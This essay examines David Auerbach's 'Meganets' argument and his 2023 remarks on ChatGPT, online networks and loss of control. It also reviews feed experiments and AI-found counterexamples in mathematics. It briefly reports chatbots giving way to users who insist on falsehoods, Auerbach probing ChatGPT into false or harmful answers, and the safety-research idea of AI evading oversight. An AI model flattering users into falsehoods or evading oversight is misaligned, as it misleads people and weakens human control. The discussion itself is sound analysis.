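# David Auerbach on AI, ChatGPT and loss of control in 2023

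## Auerbach, "Meganets" and the interviews of 2023

David Auerbach is an American technology writer who worked as a software engineer at Microsoft and Google. In his second book, *Meganets* (2023), he argued that the companies running the largest online networks, including Facebook and Google, have lost control of them because hundreds of millions of users change them faster than anyone can follow. The book went on sale on 14 March 2023, amid public alarm about artificial intelligence that the chatbot ChatGPT had set off a few months earlier. Interviewers asked him about chatbots as well as Facebook. He told them that the loss of control people feared from AI had already happened in ordinary online networks, and that chatbots return what people have fed into them rather than thinking.

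Auerbach worked on Microsoft's Messenger chat service in the late 1990s and at Google from 2004 to 2008. He described his engineering work as "really arcane backend server stuff" in *What is the Meganet?* (2023), an interview with Paul Little for the New Zealand Listener. At Google he also saw how AI was being used at the time, including in the search engine. He told The Free Press, an American online magazine, that when something went wrong there, AI tended to make the fault harder to explain and harder to fix without breaking something else. From 2013 to 2016 he wrote a weekly column for Slate called "Bitwise", according to his own list, *Publications*. He reused the name for his first book, *Bitwise: A Life in Code* (2018), a memoir of his years in the industry. His earlier writing on AI includes a 2013 essay in Nautilus, "AI Has Grown Up and Left Home", and a 2014 Slate article on Roko's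 basilisk, a thought experiment from the LessWrong forum in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it.

### What a meganet is

The book's definition, which the technology podcaster John Koetsier read aloud to Auerbach in *Artificial intelligence out of control?*, starts from a "persistent, evolving and opaque data network" that controls, or at least heavily influences, how people see the world. The network's two components are a mass of servers running algorithms and AI, and the millions of people who are on those servers often or all the time. The whole idea rests on a feedback loop in which what the users do changes what the servers do, which in turn changes what the users do next.

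"Persistent" means that the network never shuts down, and "evolving" means that it is never in the same state twice. "Opaque" means that even a meganet's administrators cannot see how it works, as Auerbach writes in a passage quoted in *Digital Appeasement*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis.

Publishers Weekly's review of *Meganets* gives a simple example of the loop, in which Amazon suggests products based on past purchases and the suggestions then influence later purchases. Suppose a few hundred people who buy a certain tent also buy a certain lantern. The recommendation software begins to show the lantern to everyone looking at the tent. Some of them buy it because they saw it there, and the software treats these purchases as more evidence that the two belong together, so it shows the lantern more widely. Since nobody at Amazon chose to promote the lantern, an engineer who wants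 to know why it is everywhere has to reconstruct thousands of small acts by customers while new purchases continue to change the recommendations.

In *Meganets*, his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-subscription service, Auerbach describes three properties that set meganets apart from ordinary networks. Volume is the quantity of data that shapes the system, which he puts in petabytes and exabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes, an exabyte a thousand times that). Velocity is the speed at which hundreds of millions of people act on the system, updating its data and algorithms. Virality is his name for the feedback itself, in which one change leads to more changes, sometimes far from where it began. Most activity on a meganet never spreads like that, but Auerbach argues that at such size and speed nobody can predict which activity will.

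By Auerbach's definition, a meganet changes rapidly and unpredictably "in proportion to" these three qualities, but he gives no units or threshold. The interviewer in *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'* questioned this, pointing out that the economy was a complex system long before Facebook. Auerbach replied that a meganet needs both people and machines, and that its complexity must reach "a certain bar" at which it affects society as a whole. He said high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, "probably" qualified. The interviewer also observed that the book doesn't use the mathematics of chaos and complexity, so Auerbach has to rely on case studies. That seems right, and it means the strength of the concept depends on the cases.

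Auerbach told the podcaster Max Sklar, in *Meganets with David Auerbach*, that he coined the word because existing terms name only separate parts (the company, the hardware, the algorithms, the user base), while the trouble comes from how the parts interact. Another reason came from his own career. Engineers at Microsoft and Google never expected to have less control over their systems over time, because they had written the code. That expectation was sound for older software. As he told Koetsier, programmers could find and fix the faults in Windows one by one, and Windows did become more stable over the years. He sees no such progress in networks that their users continually reshape.

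### Large language models and the two meanings of "loss of control"

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that produces text by prediction. Its developers train the model on an enormous body of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next word or fragment of a word. After each error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model. The trained model can continue almost any passage plausibly, and it answers a question by continuing the text one fragment at a time. Further training on sample answers and people's ratings gives it the manner of an assistant. According to Schneier on Security's *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), the training material ranges from textbooks to social media posts and speech from film and television, but includes very little of the unscripted talk that makes up most human speech.

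Whether such a system is a meganet is less clear than Auerbach sometimes suggests. In his summary of the book he lists ChatGPT alongside Facebook, Bitcoin and the online game Fortnite. But he told The Free Press that "the problem isn't AI per se" and that trouble starts when AIs are "hooked to these meganets", which implies that AIs are separate from meganets.

The definition fits chatbots loosely at best. A purchase on Amazon can change what the next customer sees within minutes, but the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023 stayed fixed between rounds of training, so one person's conversation did not change it for the next person. Auerbach described a slower loop to Koetsier, in which a chatbot produces frightening fantasies, journalists write about them, and the articles go into the training data of its successor. This takes months and depends on developers, who decide what to train on. Auerbach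 acknowledges their role when he recommends more care in selecting and filtering training data. Of his three properties, chatbots plainly had volume, but it is doubtful that they had velocity.

Auerbach and AI safety researchers use the phrase "loss of control" for different things. Auerbach means that nobody, including a network's owners, can find and correct individual items or behaviours in it reliably enough to steer it in detail. Companies still use blunt measures that affect everything at once. Auerbach cites the limit Facebook set in 2020 on how many people a user could forward a link to at one time.

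In AI safety, "loss of control" refers to an AI system acting outside human direction, with no reliable way to stop or correct it. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, uses the phrase in roughly this sense. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains that this could happen if AI systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* describes the danger as hypothesized and adds that regaining control could be very costly or even impossible. Definitions still vary considerably between documents.

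The practical difference is that Auerbach's loss of control can occur even when the off switch works, while in the safety researchers' version the switch fails. He conceded in the *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'* that the meganet would be dead if everyone could agree to shut down Facebook, but people do not agree, so it continues. Evidence for one kind of loss of control is not automatically evidence for the other, because a company may be unable to police two billion people's posts but able to halt a language model, or the reverse.

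Near the end of the book, Auerbach wrote that the real threat to human self-determination is a network driven by "the inscrutable collective impulses of groups of humans" and fairly routine computing, rather than an AI like Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

### The appearances, month by month

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, fifteen weeks before *Meganets* went on sale. Auerbach must have finished most of the text by then, so his comments on the new chatbots come largely from the book's publicity. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, made news with alarming conversations. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on the day the book went on sale, and later in March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

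The earliest dated interview, IT World Canada's *David Auerbach, author of Meganets* (2023), appeared on 4 March, ten days before the book. Jim Love asked whether the AI takeover people feared might already have happened. Auerbach said that systems like ChatGPT were not "intelligent in a human way", but that a machine able to fool people into thinking so was itself a problem, especially if it behaved unpredictably. He doubted that calls for transparency would restore control, since nobody could audit Facebook or Twitter either. He was still more cheerful than the book's subtitle suggests. "That nobody's got the control – that's better than somebody having it," he told Love, complaining that people took him for a much greater pessimist than he was.

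In the same month, Andrew Anthony interviewed Auerbach for the Observer, the British Sunday newspaper, and WIRED printed an excerpt from the book. The conversation with Koetsier on the TechFirst podcast must also date from the spring, because Koetsier mentions the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which happened on 10 March. Auerbach explains how his two subjects connect most clearly in this interview. He groups the chatbots' threats and declarations of love with the 2021 surge in GameStop shares, because in both cases many people's uncoordinated actions produced something nobody had designed. He compares such systems to the weather, which people cope with but do not expect to control.

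The Free Press published its interview with Auerbach in April, the month after the pause letter. It includes his response to the letter and some of his own trials of ChatGPT, making it the fullest source on his views of AI itself. On 15 May, the author and podcaster Sam Harris released an episode with him, *The Digital Multiverse* (2023). The topics Harris lists include the impossibility of fighting misinformation, deepfakes, and the weaknesses of large language models.

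Sklar's episode of the Local Maximum podcast is undated, but it was probably recorded around late May or a little later, because Auerbach mentions AI inventing court cases. That story broke in late May, when a New York lawyer had to explain a filing full of them. The episode adds Auerbach's account of where control went. He says each user has a small share of it, and these shares add up to what programmers and administrators have lost. For AI, that share is the training data, which people in general wrote, rather than the programmers.

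By 13 July, when Little's interview came out, Auerbach had written about an OpenAI safety statement on his Substack newsletter, Auerstack. In the statement, OpenAI acknowledged a limit to what a company can learn in a laboratory and called learning from real-world use critical. Auerbach took this as an admission that OpenAI lacked control of its own system: "we are all guinea pigs". That reading is a stretch, because OpenAI conceded that it cannot foresee everything its system will do in public, and a company may fail to foresee a fault and still be able to correct it afterwards. He also predicted to Little, though not in most of the other interviews, that AI-written text would follow the majority voice and push people towards a narrower, less flexible language.

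He also appeared on several smaller programmes, including *David Auerbach*, an episode of Steven Parton's podcast for the education company Singularity, and ARTICLE 19's *Who controls Big Tech?*, hosted by the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker. Their themes also appear in the longer interviews.

### Gaps in the record

Most of this material was spoken, and software transcribed some of it. Koetsier warns that an AI produced his transcript and that it probably contains errors. The transcript omits the opening words of the sentence in which Auerbach explains what chatbots are "actually doing". IT World Canada quotes him as naming "three C's" where he evidently said three V's. The printed version of the book summary he recorded himself expands LLM as "Language Learning Modules", which could be his mistake or an editor's. His exact wording in these places is not very reliable, but his general meaning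 is consistent from one interview to the next.

Harris has made only the first 37 minutes of their conversation public, and the rest is for subscribers. Auerbach's list of publications has nothing from 2023 except *Meganets*, and its latest essay dates from the summer of 2020. His newsletter, *Auerstack*, is the likelier place to find considered writing on AI from 2023, since he told Sklar that he had been discussing these issues there. It is still running, according to its entry in Reletter's directory, though its recent issues are about Homer and Nabokov.

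Interviewers also made some of the boldest suggestions. Love suggested in the opening question that a takeover had already happened. When the interviewer in *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'* proposed that a collective intelligence had already conquered humanity, Auerbach would not say whether a meganet counts as an intelligence, only that "it's out of our control".

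## The case that online networks are already out of control

Auerbach argues that the owners of large online networks could not control them in detail even with the best intentions, so demanding that they do so is a waste of effort.

The argument starts with the software behind feeds and recommendations, which uses many numbers, called weights, to set how much each signal (a like, a purchase, a minute spent watching) counts towards what a user sees next. Every click slightly changes some of those weights or the data behind them. As with Amazon's lantern, the system has changed by the time an engineer works out why it did something. A rumour that takes off may be over before the moderators understand it, so they end up, as Auerbach put it to Sklar, solving the last crisis while the next one is already under way. The owner is left with tools that don't require anyone to understand individual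 posts, such as a cap on sharing or a ban on a whole class of content.

The step about inspection is the weakest. An engineer can save a copy of yesterday's system and study it at leisure. A company can also show two versions of a feed to two random groups of users and see which one spreads more abuse, without fully understanding either. So the argument depends mostly on whether harmful surges spread faster than anyone can respond.

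None of this requires an intelligent machine, which is why Auerbach could place the "genuine threat to human self-determination" in ordinary networks instead of superpowerful AI. A crude sorting rule is enough if enough people give it input and react to what it shows them. Each person then responds to a picture of the world that nobody chose and that other people's reactions created.

Auerbach makes two claims when he compares online networks to the weather. The first is about prediction. Weather is chaotic in the technical sense, which means that physicists know its laws but tiny differences in today's air grow until detailed forecasts fail. Auerbach thinks the fate of a post depends on small accidents in the same way. His second claim is that nobody controls the networks, just as nobody controls the weather. This doesn't follow from the first, and Facebook's engineers do decide how a feed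 ranks its posts. In a passage of the book that The New Atlantis quotes, he adds tides and plate tectonics to the comparison, though tides are an odd choice because almanacs predict them years ahead. His comparison with a market economy fits better, because governments routinely influence economies without setting every price.

Auerbach says companies don't admit they are helpless because executives would rather look evil than powerless. He cites an internal Facebook memo from 2020 that tried to counter the idea that the company was slow to spot misuse and couldn't control its content. Auerbach says this idea worried executives because it was true. But a company would want to counter it whether or not it was true, and claiming helplessness can also be convenient for a firm that faces regulation.

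He doesn't find the situation wholly bad, because he prefers that nobody have control, and he told IT World Canada that very few people have enough of it to make a difference. He cites Elon Musk as an owner who expected to bend Twitter to his will and failed. (Musk did change who got a verification badge and which banned accounts came back, so the example is less clear than Auerbach makes it.) The interviewer in *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'* suggested that if owners can't control these networks, Russia can't use them to swing elections either. Auerbach partly agreed. He expected interference, but thought that even the Russians would have trouble finding out whether it had worked. This view is somewhat at odds with his remedies, all of which need somebody with enough control to apply them.

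### GameStop

GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops, is the best documented of his cases because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, later examined it. Hedge funds had bet against the company by short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. If the price rises, the seller's potential losses are unlimited, and a seller who abandons the bet has to buy shares, which pushes the price higher. Through 2020 the number of GameStop shares sold short was close to the number in existence. Members of WallStreetBets, a forum on the website Reddit, saw that they could trap the funds by buying shares and refusing to sell.

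GameStop's share price rose from $17.25 on 4 January 2021 to $347.51 on 27 January, according to Media Manipulation Casebook's *Meme War*. The next day it touched $483. By the end of the first week of February it had fallen more than 86% from that price, to below $68, according to Harty (2021) in *GameStop report from SEC sheds new light on meme stock mania*. Fox Business' *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’* reports that the number of accounts trading the stock on a given day rose from under 10,000 at the start of January to almost 900,000 late in the month.

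In this feedback loop, a rising price produced news and boasts, which brought in buyers, who raised the price further. The SEC's staff found no hidden plot, and they supported Auerbach on one point. They found that short sellers' purchases were only a small fraction of the buying, and that enthusiasm kept the price up for weeks.

Other details fit Auerbach's account less well. He told Koetsier that there was no explicit collusion, but the forum's members had an openly declared goal, and Media Manipulation Casebook describes a collective campaign. The surge was also slow enough for people to notice. Law & Liberty's *The Digital Forces Commandeering Human Life*, a review of the book, says the stock rose 1,500% overnight, but the climb took more than three weeks. Brokers had time to act, and several temporarily restricted purchases, probably because the clearing houses that guarantee trades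 had demanded more collateral from them. Such restrictions are the kind of blunt tool Auerbach describes, though the brokers seem to have used them to protect themselves rather than to steer the price.

Auerbach's interviewer wrote that the SEC had publicly admitted losing control. The SEC's staff report suggests otherwise, and Harty summarizes it as concluding that the markets worked as designed. Auerbach said that the buyers were doing nothing illegal and that only a police state could stop them. If he is right, the SEC lacked grounds to intervene, which is different from lacking the means. It is also unclear which network was supposed to be out of control, since Reddit could have closed the forum at any time.

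### Facebook, RuneScape and China

Facebook's conduct around the 2020 American election is a different kind of evidence, because here the owner did act. The company banned political advertising and stopped people from forwarding a link to more than five others at a time. Auerbach infers that Facebook could not tell misleading advertisements from accurate ones, since otherwise it would have removed only the misleading ones. (He places the full ban before the vote, but Facebook refused only new political advertisements in the final week and stopped them all once the polls had closed.) The inference is reasonable, but a company that could tell them apart might still prefer a blanket ban because, as Auerbach mentioned to Sklar, nobody accused Facebook of bias over it.

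In the online game RuneScape, players earn a virtual currency by repetitive work. When Venezuela's economy collapsed in 2017, many Venezuelans began doing this work for a living because the game's currency was more stable than their own. The new currency they generated caused hyperinflation inside the game, and other players called for Venezuelans to be segregated. By Auerbach's account, the company could not control the inflation of its own game's currency. Law & Liberty's review also recounts an older case from the game World of Warcraft. In 2005, a disease that the designers had meant for one group of advanced players escaped through the players' pets and spread to crowded areas. The company failed to contain it but was able to end it with a hard reset.

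Auerbach uses China to show that even a government with a great many censors can't suppress dissent completely. A reader replied beneath the published interview that modern censors tolerate local grumbling and step in when part of the network is about to erupt in a mass reaction. The reader offers no evidence, but if this is right, a government can let some dissent through and still have a great deal of control over explosive spread, which Auerbach considers untameable. His own book seems to allow for this. According to Law & Liberty, it says that China's Social Credit System, which blacklists citizens and companies for misconduct, does not follow the meganet model, because its censors sit outside the systems they monitor and so limit the feedback.

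Auerbach chose his cases because something had gone wrong in them. They show that owners can lose control and help explain how, but they can't show how often it happens, because nobody has counted the surges that moderators caught early or the far larger number that died out on their own. Some of the book's examples don't show a loss of control at all. Bonnie Kristian, who reviewed it for The New Atlantis, points to the three stories that open its first chapter, which she calls fantasy, deception and confusion. Iranian architects design a skyscraper to hold a water park and a cryptocurrency mine, but never build it. Singapore's government breaks a promise about its Covid-tracing data. Estonia's president announces blockchain technology that turns out to be simpler software.

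### Inability or choice

Harris raised the most familiar objection, that platforms amplify divisive material because advertising rewards them for holding people's attention. Kristian makes the same case, noting that Facebook at times declined to demote posts that users had rated "bad for the world" because doing so reduced engagement. The company had a way to reduce such material and gave it up for commercial reasons. Kristian adds that Facebook doesn't have to rank posts by algorithm, or run its 2023 version instead of its 2007 one, so even if it can't be controlled as a meganet, it could stop being one.

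In reply, Auerbach told Sklar that the failure comes from inability, not from a lack of will or a money motive. His best example is pandemic misinformation. Critics on all sides attacked Facebook over it, and the company made little money from it, so he concludes that Facebook would have solved the problem if it could. He also points to erratic moderation, in which mild users get two-week bans while others post vile material freely.

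But he told Sklar that platforms do have some success in removing child pornography, because nearly everyone agrees that it should be removed. This is a bigger concession than he seems to notice. If companies can find individual items once society agrees on what to remove, then part of what he calls loss of control is disagreement over what counts as misinformation or abuse. He recognises that deciding what to remove and finding it are both difficult, but his conclusion rests almost entirely on the difficulty of finding it.

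Like the interviewer who brought up the economy, Kristian doubts that meganets are new. He alludes to "I, Pencil", Leonard Read's 1958 essay about how nobody knows everything that goes into making a pencil. If that is true even of pencils, meganets aren't distinctive merely because nobody understands the whole. Auerbach would have to point to speed again, and Kristian replies that defences often lag behind new weapons and later catch up.

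Based on the cases alone, Auerbach is mostly right about individual posts. Companies in 2023 could not reliably judge billions of them, and a different business model would not have changed that. But Kristian is right about the systems that spread posts, because companies can set how strongly a feed favours popular posts, as Facebook did.

### Silencing the hubs

The interviewer who asked about Russia also raised an objection based on network mathematics. Most accounts in a social network have few connections, while a small number of hubs have enormous followings. Deleting accounts at random therefore does little damage, but deleting the hubs can break the network, much as closing Chicago's O'Hare airport disrupts flights across North America. A company that wanted to stop a story from spreading would need to silence only the influencers.

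Auerbach replied that when a hub disappears, its audience can regroup around others. He described this as a feeling and cited only China's leaky censorship in support. The claim is somewhat plausible, since followers can switch accounts more easily than passengers can switch airports. But GameStop's later history fits poorly with his view. He had told Koetsier that Keith Gill, the investor known online as Roaring Kitty who became the face of the 2021 surge, would not be at the centre of things in future. In 2024, when the craze seemed a distant memory, Gill returned, first with a few cryptic memes and then on YouTube, and Fortune (2024) still called him the most prominent GameStop evangelist.

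### The remedies and the experiments

Since Auerbach thinks people judge posts too slowly and machines too inaccurately, most of his remedies don't depend on a post's content. He wants platforms to slow down anything that is spreading too fast, by limiting forwarding or temporarily lowering its rank. He would also have them make the loudest accounts less prominent and quieter ones more prominent. Finally, he suggests mixing in content unlike what a user normally sees and adding some randomness, so that feedback loops pushing in different directions partly cancel out. The Gospel Coalition describes another proposal from the book, in which users take turns and wait to post again until enough others have posted, and doubts that many would accept it.

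Auerbach considers slowing the most feasible of these, though he admits it won't work for share trading. He says that Facebook and TikTok have had more success with untargeted measures than with targeted ones, but gives no figures. According to Law & Liberty, he also concedes a temporary risk to civil liberties.

One test of slowing a network is the messaging service WhatsApp's decision to cut the number of people or groups a user could forward a message to at once from 20 to five. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) mapped public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, with 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users in India alone. They then simulated a rumour spreading like an infection. One random user shares it, everyone in the receiving groups is exposed, and each exposed person has some chance of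 passing it on. A limit of five slowed the spread by one to two orders of magnitude compared with a limit of 256, the number WhatsApp allowed for broadcast messages at the time, but it did not stop highly contagious content from reaching the whole network.

That result is better for Auerbach than it may look. The researchers found that 80% of real images circulated for no more than two days, so a long enough delay could outlast many of them. The study also gives some support to his view of hubs. At the time, WhatsApp capped groups at 256 members, which prevented giant hubs, but messages in the simulation still got through. However, the model leaves out how people change their behaviour when they meet a limit.

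The results for mixing in unlike content are worse. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a network of 500 users. Each had a profile drawn from American election survey data, and a language model decided what each user posted and reposted and whom they followed. Over 10,000 steps, the users sorted themselves by party until roughly 92% of ties among members of the two parties were within a party (an average score of −0.84 on a scale where −1 means no cross-party ties). About a tenth of the users had 75–80% of all followers. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. That overstates it a little, because half of each user's timeline consisted of strangers' posts, selected to favour those with many reposts.

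They then tried six changes in deliberately extreme form, among them close relatives of Auerbach's proposals:

| Change to the feed | Followers of the largest account (average of five runs) | Effect on partisanship |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Newest posts first, no boost for popularity | 56 | Same sorting by party; extreme users gained influence |
| Less visibility for much-reposted content | 132 | No measurable effect |
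| More posts from political opponents | 188 | Little effect |
| More posts that score well for empathy and reasoning | 168 | Slightly more cross-party ties; extreme users lost much of their advantage |

Making loud voices less prominent did spread attention more evenly, as Auerbach hoped. Showing people their opponents' posts had almost no effect, because the simulated users kept engaging with their own side. The only change that clearly reduced the advantage of extreme users relied on judging content, which Auerbach advises against. None of the six changes tested randomness itself.

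Language models that simulate social media users may exaggerate how partisans behave. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) offers some reassurance. It reports a simulation with 13,835 artificial users and real Twitter posts. When the researchers added verified news to feeds, engagement with news moved in the same direction as in a comparable study of human subjects. This comparison did not cover hostility between parties.

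Experiments on real users give mixed results for Auerbach's approach. Of two large field trials that exposed people to more of the other party's content, one reduced polarization and the other increased it. Trials on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 campaign found no evidence that a chronological feed changed political attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) review this evidence in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, then take the opposite approach to Auerbach's by targeting particular posts.

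The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. After three days without changes, some participants spent a week with flagged posts moved far down their feeds, while others saw extra flagged posts. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

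The first group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group and afterwards felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale. The second group felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American attitudes, but given the margins of error, each could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than four degrees. They found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X.

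This is a problem for Auerbach's view that machines can't judge content accurately enough. The researchers found that the model agreed with trained human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and they ran it on live feeds without the company's help. If outsiders can do that with a browser extension, X could presumably do it too. But the experiment changed only a small number of people's feeds. If X demoted such posts for everyone, the people who write them would have a strong reason to adapt, and nobody has yet tested how well the ranking would work if they did.

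## What he concluded from ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot

Auerbach said in 2023 that chatbots produce language without understanding any of it, a view he based partly on trying to break one. That view is hard to reconcile with a language model's ability to judge posts this well.

### His trials of ChatGPT

Auerbach told The Free Press that he knew "where to poke" ChatGPT "to get it to throw up." He got it to claim that five is not a prime number and that people should tolerate various extremist or racist groups. It also tended to do badly when he asked it to explain itself, for instance to say why something was funny. But when a friend asked it for a joke about Ovid's *Metamorphoses* in the style of the comedian Richard Pryor, Auerbach thought the result was pretty good.

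Auerbach took the mistake about five as a sign that ChatGPT worked very differently from human intelligence. One example is probably enough to support that, but not to show that the model couldn't do arithmetic. He did not tell the interviewer what he had typed or which version he had used. Chatbots of that period often agreed when a user insisted on something false, so a model could answer a plain question correctly and then change its answer when pressed. Their output is also partly random, so the same question can get different answers. A fair test would ask neutral questions about many numbers, repeat each one several times, and compare the error rate with the rate for leading questions.

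The answer about extremists is better evidence for his book's argument. Auerbach explained it as a side effect of OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT politically bland. The company had pushed the model to tolerate almost anything, and he only had to find a case where tolerance was the wrong response. OpenAI had used a blunt measure because it lacked fine-grained control, though it could still retrain the model afterwards.

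### Clever Hans

In his conversation with Harris, Auerbach compared chatbots to Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed he had taught it to calculate. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the real explanation by varying who asked the questions. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and usually wrong otherwise. The horse had learned to watch people, who tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when he reached it.

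Auerbach told The Free Press that if someone asks an AI for its darkest desires, it looks up the phrase and gives back what the person wants. ChatGPT in early 2023 didn't look anything up, but a question about dark desires does make dark replies more likely, so his point that the wording cues the answer still holds.

The comparison is useful because it suggests a test, asking questions whose answers the questioner doesn't know. This is enough for a horse, which has nowhere to get the answer except somebody's face, but a chatbot's training text may contain it. A chatbot therefore needs a question with an answer that can be checked but that nobody has written down. Open problems in mathematics meet both conditions. In 2023 no chatbot had solved a significant one, and Auerbach did not expect machines to reason any time soon.

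### Two open problems

When n points are placed on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart depends on how the points are arranged. Evenly spaced points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős described a more carefully spaced grid that gives n to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

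In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. That is roughly one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, but the conjecture had ruled out any fixed gain of this kind.

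The method came from algebraic number theory. One can build Erdős's grid from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that contain many more elements of size exactly one, and projected the resulting high-dimensional lattice onto the plane. Taking larger and larger pieces of a single such system only gives Erdős's bound again, so the model moved to a richer system at every step.

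The questioners probably didn't cue the model. *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, in Scientific American, reports that the team asked it whether Erdős was right. Most experts thought he was, so a model that picked up on their expectations would have tried to prove the conjecture. There was also no long exchange in which someone might have nudged it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then worked with OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. The paper also quotes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look" from the model's working.

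The proof partly fits Auerbach's picture of a system manufacturing things out of vast resources. Its tools were decades old, and Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who examined it, told Scientific American that the literature contained very similar ideas that the model hadn't credited. Her colleague Timothy Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because patience and trial and error might produce a disproof, whereas a proof would have needed deep insight. But human mathematicians also work from the literature, and none of them had combined these tools and ideas. A proof also fails if any step is wrong, so producing plausible sentences would not have been enough.

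The second result concerns maps made of polynomials, which take one point (here, three numbers) and return another. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two points close enough together to the same place. According to the Jacobian conjecture, it would then never send any two points to the same place, however far apart, and another polynomial map could undo it.

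Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in July 2026 that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens recounts in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Terence Tao works through the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0).

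Checking the counterexample takes very little time, but finding it is much harder. The determinant of such a map could have more than a thousand terms that all have to cancel, and Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would locate one. People had a larger part in this discovery than in OpenAI's. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the example with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge, in his announcement, credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model with work leading to the map. But neither man already had the answer, so they couldn't have cued the model to give it.

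Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, describes asking Claude a couple of days later what most mathematicians had believed about the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem was still open, presumably because its training text predated the news. Auerbach could fairly cite this as a chatbot returning what people had fed into it. But it is a poor example of cueing, because the question correctly assumed a counterexample and Claude rejected that.

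Models have therefore passed the test that Clever Hans failed. Auerbach may still have been right about the ChatGPT he tried, but he was wrong that reasoning was a long way off, because the unit distance proof came only about three years later.

### Reasoning and consciousness

Auerbach also told The Free Press that these machines are "not anywhere close to conscious or sentient". The mathematical results don't settle that, because a system might work through a proof without experiencing anything, and an animal can have experiences without being able to add, as Clever Hans presumably did.

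He tended to conflate the two claims. In a single answer, he told Koetsier that chatbots don't mean what they say, don't understand it, and have no brain inside them. The 2026 results count heavily against him if "understand" means applying ideas correctly to new cases, but they are irrelevant if it means having some inner experience of what the words are about.

His better argument explains why people are so easily convinced. Until now, everything that used language this well also had emotions and intentions, so people attribute these to chatbots out of habit. A model that has learned from human descriptions of feelings will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything. A chatbot's declaration of love is therefore very weak evidence that it is conscious, and a denial of consciousness would be equally weak evidence that it isn't. Auerbach also mentioned the failed 1950s predictions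 of sentient machines. Those forecasters were too optimistic about the date, but their error is little evidence about any particular machine built later.

### The WIRED excerpt

In the *Meganets* excerpt printed in WIRED, Auerbach also argued that AI can find patterns in text without grasping what the text means. One of his examples is testing who wrote a work attributed to Shakespeare. Software can do this without understanding the play, by counting features such as common words and comparing the counts with writing of known authorship. Another example is the French "tu" and "vous", the familiar and formal words for "you". A system can learn where each usually appears, but the choice depends on the relationship between two people, which the text may never state. He also discussed Perspective, a Google filter that estimates how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. Such a filter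 can react to an ugly word in a harmless sentence and miss an insult made in polite language.

This led him to forecast that networks would move away from human language, because the AI running them could not understand it. His reasoning was sensible for the software he knew, since a company that can't interpret what its users write has good reason to prefer signals that need no interpretation, such as clicks and ratings.

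The forecast depended on AI staying bad at language, but AI has become good at it. People now mostly use AI by typing or speaking ordinary sentences, even for very specialised work, as when researchers put Erdős's conjecture to a general-purpose model. Developers also write prose to shape how a model behaves. Social networks still rank posts largely by clicks and viewing time, as they did before 2023, but the browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues built shows that they no longer have to. Auerbach himself later worried that machines would produce too much human language, and that this AI-written text would narrow the language people use.

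### Sydney

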